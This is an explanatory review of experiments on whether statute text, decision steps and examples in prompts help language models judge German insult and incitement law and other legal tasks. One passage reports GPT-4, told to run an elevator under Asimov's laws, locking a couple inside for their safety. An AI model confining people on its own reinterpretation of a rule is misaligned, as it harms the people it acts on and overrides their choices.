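# Why detailed instructions alone may not make language models follow legal norms, and what exposure to statutes and case types in training adds

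## Legal judgement tasks and the ways a model can be given the law

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict text from a very large collection of it. Lawyers, online platforms and researchers now use these models to judge how the law applies to particular facts, such as whether a post is criminal or which charge fits an act. Each judgement depends on a legal norm, a rule of law that attaches a consequence to conduct, such as a section of a criminal code. Someone can include the norm in the prompt, the text that the model receives with the question, or the norm may already have appeared in the text on which developers trained the model.

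Section 185 of the German Criminal Code makes insult an offence. Suppose a model has to say whether a tweet breaks it. The user can paste the section into the prompt, add definitions and list the points to check. The model may also have seen section 185 many times in training, along with court decisions and news reports about people convicted under it. Usually the model has some help from both the prompt and its training, so it is hard to tell which led to a correct answer, or what was missing if the answer is wrong.

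### What the tasks ask

In a legal judgement task, a model gets facts or a text and must say how a legal norm applies. The tweet question is a punishability task from GermEval, a German contest in which research teams all work on the same data. In 2026, teams had to determine whether tweets fall under sections 185 to 187 of the Criminal Code. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) distinguish the three offences in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*. Insult is an expression of contempt, typically an opinion. Defamation is a disparaging factual claim, made to third parties, whose truth nobody can establish. Intentional defamation is a false claim that the speaker knows to be false. Teams had to give a single yes or no covering all three offences.

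*Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) scored 100 hateful tweets from 0 to 3 under the hate speech laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. Three annotators, with backgrounds in criminal law, criminology and European law, read the tweets against each law. A tweet's score is the number of annotators who thought it prosecutable under that law, so one tweet can have three different scores. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020) split the decision under the European Union's rules on incitement into parts, using separate models to identify whom a post targets and what it does to them.

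Charge and statute prediction starts from the facts of a criminal case. The standard dataset is the one that Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *CAIL2018*, built from more than 2.6 million cases published by China's Supreme People's Court. A system reads the facts and must name the applicable articles of the code, the charge and the prison term. According to *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022), the dataset covers 183 articles and 202 charges, and it keeps only cases with one defendant and only charges and articles that occur more than 30 times. Rare case types drop out that way. (A case type is a recurring kind of fact situation that courts or prosecutors treat alike under a norm.)

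In outcome prediction, a model predicts how a case ends. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) study an earlier decision, in which the prosecutor either charges the suspect or drops the case because the evidence is too thin, the conduct is not a crime, or the crime does not call for punishment. They criticise court data for covering only the cases that prosecutors took to trial, and fewer than 0.1% of Chinese public prosecutions have ended in acquittal since 2010. A model trained only on judgments therefore gets many examples of theft but hardly any of similar cases that prosecutors dropped.

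Citation by rule differs from the other tasks. The *Bluebook* is a manual of more than 500 pages that sets out how American lawyers cite their sources. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl and Martínez, 2025) turns it into 2,058 queries. In 914 of them, the model gets full details of a source and must write the whole citation; in the other 1,144, it fills in one missing piece. Answers must match exactly, including italics and small capitals. The *Bluebook* is not a criminal code, but it has no open-textured terms like "insult", whose limits a statute leaves to the courts, so the test isolates the ability to follow a written rule.

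The benchmark *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) separates knowing a rule from applying it by sorting 162 tasks according to the kind of reasoning they need. In rule-recall tasks, the model has to produce the rule from memory, for example the four requirements for a class action in US federal court. In rule-conclusion tasks, the prompt always includes the rule. It might state that the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of movable goods while the common law governs services and real estate, and then ask which covers the sale of a bicycle. A punishability task that names only "section 185" tests both recall and application, so a wrong answer does not show which one failed.

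### Where the law can enter

**Pre-training** is the first and by far the largest stage. The developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text in a broad corpus, gradually adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Statutes and judgments in the corpus are treated like any other text. *It's All Training* (2026) cites $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations for Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards. At the 20% chip utilisation that the paper assumes for its own runs, this would take about a million hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. Almost nobody who wants a model to know section 185 can afford that, so in practice they rely on whatever the developer's corpus contained. "Exposure" here means that given statutes or case types appear in a model's training text, as opposed to its prompt.

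**Continued pre-training** extends pre-training on a narrower corpus. It also changes the weights, and it needs no labels. The developers of the Chinese legal model in *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) started from a general model with seven billion parameters (that is, weights) and trained it further on 200 GB of text. Only a fifth of that was legal: books, papers, statutes, rulings and contracts. The rest was general text, included to stop the model from losing its other abilities. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Meet Law*, place the turn to this method between 2019 and 2021, with Legal-BERT, a small model trained on 12 GB of English legal text. The experiments in *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026), at a similar scale, took only 18 to 20 hours per model on a single graphics card. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026),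 in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Law*, list outdated knowledge as a main risk, since the weights keep the old version of a section after parliament has amended it.

**Fine-tuning** adjusts the weights on examples of the task itself, here posts or case facts with the right answer attached. What the model meets at this stage is mostly case types. The text of the statute may not appear at all. Changing every weight is expensive, so most researchers now train low-rank adapters. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, they leave $W$ alone and learn two thin matrices whose product they add to it (up to a scaling constant):

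$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},\; r \ll d, k$$

With $d = k = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, there are about 131,000 numbers to learn instead of 16.8 million. Both Gnadt and colleagues and Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, used QLoRA, a variant that also stores the frozen weights at four bits each. Steigerwald and colleagues trained their models in two ways. One teaches the model to write out the label as text. The other adds a classification head, a small extra network that uses the model's internal state at the end of the input to score each class. With a head, the researcher can weight mistakes on the rare class more heavily during training.

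Fine-tuning a model on legal questions can cost little in computing. *ImmigrationQA* (2026) reports spending $10 on a two-hour run that fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on questions about US immigration law, and $18 to have a larger model write about 17,000 training questions and answers. Expert labels take longer to produce. Korre and colleagues' annotators needed about ten hours for one round of 100 tweets under the three laws, including three hours to read the legislation.

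**Legal conditioning** leaves the weights untouched. It puts legal information into the prompt, and whatever it achieves lasts only as long as that prompt. Gnadt and colleagues tried four grades of it:

- the numbers and titles of the sections, nothing more;
- the same with a description of what counts as a defamatory offence;
- six yes-or-no decision steps, all in one prompt (does the post target a living person or a specific group, is it disparaging, and so on);
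- the same six steps as six separate prompts, with the final label worked out from the answers.

The lowest grade relies entirely on what the model learned in training, so it roughly tests the model's exposure to the law. Conditioning requires longer prompts and, at the top grade, six calls to the model for every post, but neither adds much expense. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) reports a total of $61.88 for about 165,000 calls on legal tasks, or less than a twentieth of a cent per call, with an average input of about 1,900 tokens (words or parts of words).

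**Demonstrations** are solved examples placed in the prompt before the tweet to be judged. Each is a tweet with its correct label, which someone has to supply. Zero-shot prompts have no demonstrations and few-shot prompts have several; Gnadt and colleagues settled on eight. The weights stay fixed here as well, so the prompt gives the model instances of a case type without training it on them.

**Retrieval** automates the choice of what goes into the prompt. A program searches a collection of statutes or solved cases and adds the texts closest to the question, judged by shared keywords or by the similarity of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *MultiJustice* (2025) uses keyword search to find one solved Chinese case to show the model before it predicts a charge. Gnadt and colleagues compared retrieving examples for each tweet with using the same set for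 every tweet. The search takes very little computation, but it can miss the right provision or return one from the wrong jurisdiction.

Prompting and training are not as distinct as this list suggests. Steigerwald and colleagues also had one model write candidate prompts for another, scored each candidate on labelled tweets and kept the best. The labels therefore influenced the final prompt, although no weights changed. Whether the weights changed is still the useful distinction for this question, because without that change the model needs the extra text in its prompt to do the task.

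### How researchers score the answers

Accuracy, the share of right answers, misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. In the GermEval defamation data, by the count of Steigerwald and colleagues, 2,848 of 3,263 labelled tweets are not punishable and 415 are. Most studies therefore report macro-F1. For each class $c$, let $TP_c$ be the items that the model correctly put in the class, $FP_c$ those that it put there wrongly and $FN_c$ those that it missed. Then, with $C$ classes,

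$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{macro-}F1 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} F1_c$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A model that answers "not punishable" every time has an accuracy of 2,848/3,263, or 87.3%. Its F1 is $2 \times 0.873 / 1.873 \approx 0.93$ on the common class but 0 on the punishable class, where it has no correct answers, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47. A model that catches 208 of the 415 punishable tweets and wrongly flags 208 harmless ones also makes 415 mistakes. Its accuracy is therefore the same, but its macro-F1 is about 0.71. Some papers, including that of Lu and colleagues, also report micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every case has exactly one label.

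Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels and corrects it for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_{c} p_c\, q_c$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two agree, and $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the shares of items that each puts in class $c$. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The constant guesser agrees with the GermEval labels 87.3% of the time, which is exactly the agreement expected by chance, so its kappa is 0. Researchers mostly use kappa to compare human annotators. If lawyers agree only loosely about a norm, a model's score against any one lawyer's labels means less.

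On an ordered scale such as that of Korre and colleagues, a near miss should count for less than a wild one. Mean absolute error does this by averaging the distance between the predicted score $\hat{y}_i$ and the true score $y_i$ over $n$ items:

$$MAE = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

Lower error is better, and the worst possible error is 3. A model can also do well here by always giving the same answer. Under UK law, 59 of the 100 tweets scored 0, 22 scored 1, 11 scored 2 and 8 scored 3, so a model that always answers 0 has an error of only 0.68.

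### Two versions of the thesis

The claim that models need exposure to the law in training has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that if two otherwise equal models get the same prompt, the one trained on text containing the statute and cases of the relevant type will judge better. The strong version is that a model without this exposure will not apply the norm adequately, however detailed the prompt.

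The weak and strong forms of the claim need different evidence, though neither implies that exposure in training is enough. A fair comparison of models with and without the extra training can support the weak form if it shows any reliable gain. The strong form is a claim about every possible prompt, so failed prompts cannot prove it, however many there are, but a single model that correctly applies an unfamiliar norm from its text alone would refute it. The strong form also needs a standard for "adequately", and perfect agreement with the labels would be an odd standard where lawyers themselves disagree.

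Published experiments rarely test the strong form directly, because few developers disclose their training data. The German Criminal Code is widely available on the public web, so the training data of a model released in 2026 almost certainly included section 185. It is much less certain that the data included many borderline insults together with how a prosecutor or court assessed them. When such a model fails with the full section in its prompt, the failure provides little evidence about models that were never trained on the statute, but it may provide more about the role of case types.

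## What applying a legal norm requires beyond knowing its text

German law students learn to apply a norm in four steps. They split it into elements (the separate conditions it sets), look up the meaning that courts have given each element, check whether the facts fit that meaning, and draw the conclusion. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) points out that lawyers in common-law countries use a closely related method, in which they state the issue and the rule, apply the rule, and conclude. A reader with only the statute book can manage the first of the four steps but often gets stuck at the second. Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, on incitement to hatred, illustrates why.

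### Incitement to hatred, element by element

Section 130(1) has two numbered parts. Number 1 covers inciting hatred against certain groups or their members, and calling for violent or arbitrary measures against them. Number 2 covers violating their human dignity by insulting, maliciously maligning or defaming them. Both apply only if the conduct is suited to disturbing the public peace, and the penalty is three months to five years in prison. In symbols, von Cossel's breakdown of number 1 is

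$$\text{offence} = (H \lor V) \land D \land (G \lor S \lor I)$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". $H$ stands for inciting hatred, $V$ for calling for violent or arbitrary measures and $D$ for being suited to disturb the public peace. The target can be a national, racial, religious or ethnic group ($G$), a "section of the population" ($S$), or an individual attacked for belonging to either ($I$). Anyone who can read the statute can write this formula down. Deciding whether $H$ or $S$ is true of a particular post is much harder.

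Most of the definitions come from the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), Germany's highest court for criminal cases. BGH (2008) is a judgment on far-right song lyrics. A regional court in Dresden had acquitted the man who sold the CDs, and the prosecutors appealed.

For the BGH, a section of the population is a group that is set apart from everyone else by shared political, religious, social, occupational or other features and is too large for its members to be individually recognisable. This definition did not settle the case, because the judges still had to decide which groups fit it. They held that "Reds" and "Leftists" are too vague to set apart, and so is "Antifa", since people under that label may have little in common except opposition to fascism, racism and nationalism. They held that communists do count, because a shared ideology unites them, whereas the Dresden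 judges had decided the opposite under the same statute. A 2009 paper by the research service of the German parliament, the Bundestag, lists more results that few readers would guess from the phrase: soldiers and Catholics are sections of the population, but the army and the churches are not.

Lawyers still disagree about whether a majority can be a protected group. *Operationalizing the legal concept of 'Incitement to Hatred' as an NLP task* (Zufall, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an early version of *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, excludes women and Germans because it treats a majority as more than a "section" of the population. Von Cossel counts Germans as a protected group but concludes that a post calling for them to be wiped out fails a different element of the offence. A majority faces no realistic threat of exclusion, so the post is not suited to disturb the public peace. Zufall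 and colleagues use a simpler test for that element, which is whether the target group lives in Germany. Both readings lead to "not punishable" for this post, so a dataset that recorded only the final label would not show the disagreement.

The conduct elements are even less precise. According to the BGH, a person incites hatred by acting on other people's feelings or intellect in a way that is objectively suited, and subjectively intended, to create or strengthen a hostile attitude towards the group. The hostility must be emotionally heightened and go beyond mere rejection or contempt. One of the songs disparaged Turks, Albanians and Russians, accusing them of running the schools and committing certain kinds of crime, but the judges found that this was not intense enough.

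BGH (2011) repeated the definition and upheld the acquittal of a far-right party official who had chanted at a march that a criminal "Ali" should go home fast. The trial judges had found that the official's words did not have to be read as an attack on foreigners living in Germany, and the BGH saw no error in that. The rule that decided the case comes from the constitutional guarantee of free expression and does not appear in section 130. When a statement has several possible meanings, a court may convict on the punishable one only after giving sound reasons for excluding the others.

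To call for violent or arbitrary measures, a speaker must be trying to get others to decide on acts such as assaults, expulsions or pogroms, not merely endorsing them. Zufall and colleagues therefore treat "Refugees out!" on its own as protected speech. Number 2 requires more than an attack on someone's honour. The speaker must attack the core of the victims' personality by presenting them as inferior and denying their right to live in the community as equals. A song that likened communists to filth and told them to get out met this test in the 2008 judgment.

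The offence also requires intent, which section 130(1) does not mention because the code deals with it elsewhere. The Dresden judges had reasoned that a layman could hardly have intended an offence in lyrics that they found defensible. The BGH rejected this reasoning, holding that an offender must know the facts and understand their social meaning, but need not understand their legal classification.

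Von Cossel ranks the elements by how open they are to interpretation. The listed groups are the most definite, though even their boundaries are not fixed. "Section of the population" is less definite, and the conduct elements are the most open, because a court has to weigh public peace and human dignity against free expression before it can apply them.

### Why definitions need further definitions

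The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea of open texture into law, borrowing the term from Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of language. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart argues that general words have a core of plain cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones, both because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and because they have not settled what they want in the cases they did not foresee. In his example, they never decided how much of the park's quiet they would give up for a child's pleasure in driving the toy car, so a judge who gets that case has to make the choice for them.

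Defining "vehicle" would not remove all doubt about what the word covers. Hart argues that rules of interpretation help but cannot settle every case, because they too consist of general words that someone must interpret. The BGH's definition of incitement has the same problem. It explains "hatred" as a "hostile attitude" that is "emotionally heightened" and goes beyond "mere rejection", and a court could reasonably ask for a definition of each phrase. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difficulty with GPT-4, which was told to run an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. These laws forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. During an imagined epidemic, the model locked a couple in the elevator for their own safety. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there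 risked more harm. The model had changed its interpretation of "harm" while the laws stayed the same.

In practice, lawyers stop defining terms at some point and compare cases instead. A lawyer unsure whether a new post goes beyond mere rejection will compare it with songs and speeches that courts have already judged. The best reason to expect case types to matter for language models too is that applying a definition to facts often relies on examples. These examples may not have to come from training, since demonstrations in the prompt could supply them.

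Some norms leave less open. Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards, and Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) bases the distinction on when the content of the law is settled. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule because lawmakers set the limit in advance, and a court only has to determine the car's speed. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because the court must also decide what speed was excessive. Rules are easier to apply but adapt badly to new circumstances, which is why, as He and colleagues note, lawmakers are sometimes deliberately vague. Most statutes mix the two, while the *Bluebook* consists almost entirely of rules. In section 130(1), for example, the range of three months to five years is a rule and "incites hatred" is a standard.

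### The case for definitions and decision steps

A defender of detailed instructions can accept this and still reply that most posts are not borderline. A list of groups and a few good definitions might settle the great majority, and a fixed order of questions would limit the hard judgement to one or two elements. German law suits this approach. *From legal to technical concept* (Zufall, Horsmann and Zesch, 2019) argues that the German deductive method, which starts from abstract rules, makes it possible to reach legal conclusions without relying on existing court decisions.

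Von Cossel provides the strongest support. A legal researcher who did not specialize in section 130 built a decision tree for it in about three hours, with a short summary of the law at each element. A language model answered the separate questions, and a program combined the answers by a fixed formula. For the best three of six models, 80 to 86% of the posts flagged this way were punishable according to the reference labels, compared with 34 to 49% of those flagged with ordinary prompts. Using 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations, he and colleagues also found that rewriting ambiguous rules or prescribing a method of interpretation made a panel of interpreters more consistent. This is a weaker result than showing that the interpretations were correct, since a panel can agree on the wrong reading.

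The final instructions in von Cossel's study were short, but they drew on knowledge of cases. The summaries used landmark decisions and included general examples, and the researcher spent another four to five hours refining the tree on about 50 pilot posts. The result therefore counts more against the strong version of the thesis than against the idea that case types matter. Even against the strong version it is not decisive, because section 130 was probably in the training data of all six models.

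### Six decisions on insult and defamation

Zufall, Horsmann and Zesch worked out a similar scheme for sections 185 to 187. Its six decisions are the steps that Gnadt and colleagues put into their prompts, and an annotator must make all of them from the text of the post alone:

1. Does the post target a living person or a specific group that stands out from the general public? Governments and companies can qualify. If there is no such target, the post is not punishable.
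2. Is it disparaging, meaning that it expresses contempt or alleges shortcomings that could lower the target's social standing? If not, it is not punishable.
3. Is the disparaging statement a factual claim or a value judgement? For a factual claim the assessment stops, because a court would have to take evidence on whether it is true. A value judgement goes on to the remaining questions.
4. Is it a formal insult, a taboo-breaking expression meant only to defame? If so, it is punishable.
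5. Does it concern a topic of public interest? If so, it is usually not punishable.
6. Is it abusive criticism, which goes beyond plausible criticism mainly in order to offend? If so, it is usually punishable.

Suppose an invented post says of an invented mayor: "Three years and the bridge is still shut. Mayor Keller is a clueless amateur who couldn't run a bake sale." Keller is a living person, so the answer at step 1 is yes. The post is disparaging because it alleges incompetence, which could lower her standing. The remark about the bridge is factual, but "clueless amateur" is an opinion, so the assessment continues. None of the words breaks a taboo, so the answer at step 4 is no. A closed bridge is a matter of public interest, so the answer at step 5 is yes. The insult is part of a complaint about the bridge, so the answer at step 6 is no and the post is not punishable.

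Small changes to the post would make it harder to assess. If it accused Keller of taking money from the builder, the assessment would stop at step 3, because nobody can verify a bribe from a tweet alone. If the author had added five sentences about her looks and her marriage, the answers to steps 5 and 6 might both be yes, and the two "usually" clauses would then support opposite conclusions. Zufall and colleagues deliberately leave such conflicts to a judge, who weighs free expression against personal honour in light of the circumstances. GermEval doesn't allow for that, so Gnadt and colleagues counted undecided posts as not punishable, giving the accused the benefit of the doubt. They note that the opposite choice would make sense for a tool that only flags posts for human review. Either way, the label for an undecided post depends on a convention about the task, which nobody could infer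 from legal knowledge.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Clarification of constitutional standards applying to criminal convictions for derogatory statements* (2020), a summary of four orders on convictions for insult, sets out what a judge has to weigh. The judge must consider whether the statement contributes to public debate or merely stirs up feeling against a person, and whether it concerns someone's public office or private life. Politicians must put up with more than minor officials must. Words that slip out in a heated argument weigh less against the speaker than planned ones, and a remark that few people heard weighs less than a post that anyone can read. Courts may skip this balancing only for attacks on human dignity, formal insults and abusive criticism, all of which the Court defines narrowly. For example, even very harsh criticism counts as abusive only if it has no discernible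 link to a factual dispute.

Two of the four cases concerned statements containing the word "antisocial". A father who had lost a dispute over contact with his daughter repeatedly called the judges "antisocial judicial criminals" on a public blog, with their names and photographs. His conviction stood. A lawyer wrote in an official complaint that the head of a veterinary office had behaved maliciously and in a "generally antisocial" way towards an animal welfare group. The Federal Constitutional Court found that this conviction violated free expression, because the criminal court had looked at the wording in the abstract without examining the situation. The criminal court had the text of section 185 and legal training, but it still got the balancing wrong.

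A tweet often doesn't show how many people read it, what provoked it or what had happened between the two parties. A model given only the tweet lacks these facts, no matter how much law it has learned or how long its instructions are. Some errors on this kind of task therefore don't show whether exposure to law in training helps.

### How people do with the statute, the steps and legal training

*Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, 2025) reports how well three groups of people did on a version of the same test, judging German posts under section 130. One group of laypeople had only the text of the statute, another had a guide that broke the decision into steps, and the third group consisted of legal experts.

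| Who judged the posts | F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople with the statute only | .69 | .31 |
| Laypeople with the decision steps | .76 | .48 |
| Legal experts | .95 | .79 |

The guide closed about a third of the gap in kappa between the first group and the experts, and about a quarter of the gap in F1. It contained definitions and examples from case law as well as the steps, so we can't tell from these figures which part helped. Even the experts did not fully agree, scoring .79. Korre and colleagues' annotators also split on 33 of the 100 tweets they judged under UK law.

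Zufall, Zhang and colleagues had two laypeople and one lawyer label 100 comments and measured their agreement on each legal element. The laypeople's kappas with the lawyer were .64 and .74 on whether a comment called for violence, but .39 and .00 on whether it incited hatred. Few comments may have fallen under incitement, which would make kappa unstable, but the pattern fits the ranking of the elements by openness. Agreement on whether the comment was punishable was much higher than on incitement, with kappas of .66 and .58. Apparently people can recognize that a comment is punishable without agreeing with a lawyer about which element it meets.

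Written instructions help people without legal training, but people with that training still do much better. This fits the view that experts draw on cases they have studied, but the comparison did not separate this from other explanations. Experts also have general practice in reading statutes, and they share habits of interpretation with the experts whose labels serve as the reference.

The figures are a poor guide to what language models need. A model may have been trained on hundreds of judgments on section 130, unlike a layperson who has never read one. People also tire of a long manual in a way that models do not, which is why Zufall, Zhang and colleagues limited their annotators to 50 texts a day. But the laypeople had lifelong experience of hearing and giving insults. When Ludwig and colleagues tested models on the same kind of posts, the models mostly agreed with the experts less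 than laypeople given only the statute did, despite any German law in their training.

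## Adding statutes, definitions and examples to the prompt: tests on punishable speech

Ludwig and colleagues tested ten kinds of prompt, from a bare section number to court definitions with solved examples. The longer prompts mostly did no better than the section number alone. Gnadt and colleagues adapted the design for insult and defamation in 2026 and found that adding more law to the prompt helped on average. In an earlier test on three countries' hate speech laws, Korre and colleagues found little overall difference. None of these researchers controlled what was in their models' pre-training data, so the results are much better evidence about instructions than about exposure to law in training.

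### Ten prompts for section 130

The test posts come from the dataset behind *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*. Its 850 real posts are unpublished, so Ludwig and colleagues used the other 150, which the dataset's creators wrote to resemble real ones. Three legal experts labelled each post. The models, all from 2024, were Command R+, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and Qwen 2. Small changes in wording can shift a model's answers, so the researchers wrote six versions of every prompt and averaged the results. The models answered in free text, then put the answer into a fixed format.

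The shortest prompt on section 130 asks whether a post is "criminally relevant" under it. Ludwig and colleagues call this title conditioning, but their sample prompt gives the section's number and not its title, "incitement to hatred". Other prompts add the text of section 130(1), a simplified version, or the text with an instruction to look for a protected group and a prohibited act before answering.

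The prompts with separate steps form a chain. The model must first determine whether the post targets a protected group, then whether it incites hatred or calls for violence against that group, or insults, slanders or disparages it. Each answer goes into the next prompt. The post counts as punishable if it targets a protected group and any of the answers about conduct is yes. Some versions of the chain add court definitions, either alone or with six solved examples per question, and one keeps the examples but drops the instructions. Two further prompts omit the criminal code and test whether Article 5(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protects the post as free speech.

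The table gives each model's agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa). The last column is the plain average of the four models.

| What the prompt contained | Command R+ | Llama 3.1 | Phi-3 | Qwen 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1), number only | .41 | .11 | .05 | .00 | .14 |
| Article 5(1), text | .04 | .09 | .24 | .00 | .09 |
| Section 130, number only | .32 | .05 | .41 | .29 | .27 |
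| Section 130, text | .32 | .00 | .17 | .20 | .17 |
| Section 130, simplified text | .22 | .00 | .38 | .17 | .19 |
| Text and a hint to check group and conduct | .17 | .12 | .09 | .15 | .13 |
| Separate steps | .21 | .00 | .00 | .20 | .10 |
| Steps and definitions | .29 | .16 | .28 | .24 | .24 |
| Examples only | .09 | .00 | .11 | .01 | .05 |
| Steps, definitions and examples | .30 | .39 | .05 | .15 | .22 |

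The prompt that gave only the number of section 130 scored at least as high as the seven longer prompts in 25 of 28 model-by-model comparisons. The three exceptions all involve Llama 3.1, which scored close to chance with the number alone but reached moderate agreement (.39) with definitions and examples.

Laypeople given only the statute had a kappa of .31, and just six of the 40 results in the table are higher. None is close to the .48 of laypeople given the decision steps. Ludwig and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on word counts from the other 149 posts, without any legal information. It scored .23, higher than 28 of the 40 results.

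Many of the differences between prompts are too small to rank them. With 150 posts, a kappa of about .33 has a standard error of roughly .08 (assuming 70% observed agreement and 55% expected by chance). Averaging over six wordings doesn't reduce this error, because the posts stay the same. The means of .27 for the bare number and .24 for steps with definitions are therefore too close to show which prompt works better. Overall, the added law brought no visible gain.

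Among the section 130 prompts that kept their instructions, those that gave the steps without definitions did worst. One possible reason is the rule that a yes to any one of the conduct questions is enough. If a model wrongly answers yes to each of five such questions 10% of the time, independently, it will wrongly flag 41% of the harmless posts about protected groups. Adding definitions made up some of the difference, raising the average from .10 to .24.

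Ludwig and colleagues also scored the individual steps for Command R+ and Qwen 2. On calls for violence, adding definitions raised kappa from .31 to .52 for Command R+ and from .58 to .68 for Qwen 2. On incitement to hatred, neither model scored above .05 with any version of the prompt, even with the Federal Court of Justice's definition and six examples. Scores for insult and slander were just as poor. The laypeople tested by Zufall and colleagues also found calls for violence much easier to recognise than incitement. A definition seems to help most where the element is already fairly clear, as Hart's argument about general words would predict. However, kappas this close to zero can also result from very few positive cases, so the size of the contrast is uncertain.

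The models identified targets better when they did not have to use the statute's categories. They scored .15 and .31 when sorting targets into those categories, and .34 and .51 when they only had to extract the group's name from the post and the researchers checked that name against a list of known targets.

### Asking about the wrong section

A model that scores decently when the prompt gives only the section number may have learned section 130 in training. Ludwig and colleagues tested this by asking Command R+ and Qwen 2 about the same posts under sections unrelated to hate speech and under nonexistent sections (the German code ends at section 358). The correct answer is then no for every post, so agreement with the section 130 labels should be about 0.

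| Section in the prompt | Command R+, number only | Qwen 2, number only | Command R+, with text | Qwen 2, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 (incitement to hatred) | .32 | .29 | .32 | .29 |
| 120 (freeing prisoners) | .52 | .35 | .03 | .16 |
| 123 (trespass) | .52 | .34 | .07 | .27 |
| 300 (serious commercial bribery) | .46 | .28 | .05 | .27 |
| 324 (water pollution) | .48 | .36 | .05 | .34 |
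| 400 (does not exist) | .40 | .37 | – | – |
| 1000 (does not exist) | .41 | .36 | – | – |

Command R+ agreed with the experts on incitement more when it was prompted about freeing prisoners (.52) than when it was prompted about incitement (.32). Both models were evidently answering some broader question, such as whether a post is nasty enough to be a crime, regardless of the statute number in the prompt. It is less clear why the wrong number improved agreement. Perhaps it made Command R+ less likely to answer yes, which would help a model that answers yes too often.

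This result removes most of the evidence that the bare section number seemed to provide for an effect of exposure in training. If citing section 1000 works as well as citing section 130, the score can't come from knowing what section 130 says. The models may still have learned the section's content without linking it firmly to its number.

Adding the text changed Command R+'s behaviour a great deal. Its agreement fell to between .03 and .07 for the irrelevant sections and stayed at .32 for section 130. So the statute in the prompt did something useful that the main results hide: it stopped the model from applying the wrong offence, although it brought judgements under the right one no closer to the experts'. Qwen 2 made less use of the text. It agreed with the incitement labels at .34 when it had the provision on water pollution in front of it, which is higher than its score with the correct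 text. (Ludwig and colleagues give that score as .29 in this test and .20 in their main results.)

They also compared each model's answers on free speech with its answers on section 130. They counted a contradiction when a model called a post both protected and punishable, or neither. Random answers would be contradictory for about half the posts. When the prompt included the legal texts instead of only the provisions' numbers, Command R+'s contradiction rate fell from 60% to 34%, while Qwen 2's rose from 27% to 38%.

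Some of the answers counted against the models may be defensible. A post can be unprotected without being incitement, for example because it is an insult under section 185. Article 5(2), which the prompts left out, also allows general laws to restrict speech that Article 5(1) covers. However, such cases are unlikely to account for most of the 60%.

### The same tweets under three countries' laws

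Another way to test whether a model uses the legal text in its prompt is to change the law while keeping the post fixed. Korre and colleagues did this in December 2024 with their 100 English tweets, all attacking immigrants or women. They asked Qwen2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (70 billion) to rate from 0 to 3 how prosecutable each tweet was. One prompt had no law, and the other included the full Greek, Italian or UK provisions. The table shows the models' mean absolute error without demonstrations, next to that of the best constant guess, computed from the label counts. That guess is 1 for Greece and 0 for Italy and the UK.

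| Law | Constant guess | Qwen2, no law | Qwen2, with law | Llama 3, no law | Llama 3, with law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.72 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.58 | 1.74 |
| Italy | 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.84 | 1.94 |
| UK | 0.68 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 1.72 | 1.42 |

Adding the law to the prompt lowered the error in three of the six pairs and raised it in the other three. All twelve model errors are well above the error of the constant guess, which ignores the tweets entirely. The improvements are also hard to attribute to the legal text, because the prompt that quotes the provisions also names the country, and the prompt without them doesn't. The name alone might account for part of a gain.

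Italy should have been the easiest case to improve by adding the text of the law. The Italian provisions punish incitement on racial, ethnic, national or religious grounds and don't mention gender, so a careful reader could rule out many of the attacks on women from the list of grounds alone. Qwen2's error fell more under Italian law than under the other two laws, but Llama 3's error rose.

Demonstrations had a larger effect. With the other 99 labelled tweets in the prompt, Qwen2's errors dropped to 0.67, 0.71 and 0.67, slightly better than the constant guess. Adding the law to these very long prompts increased the error in five of six comparisons. With only four, eight or twelve demonstrations, adding the law reduced the error in 12 of 18 comparisons. Across all 30 comparisons, it reduced the error in 16, increased it in 13 and made no difference in one.

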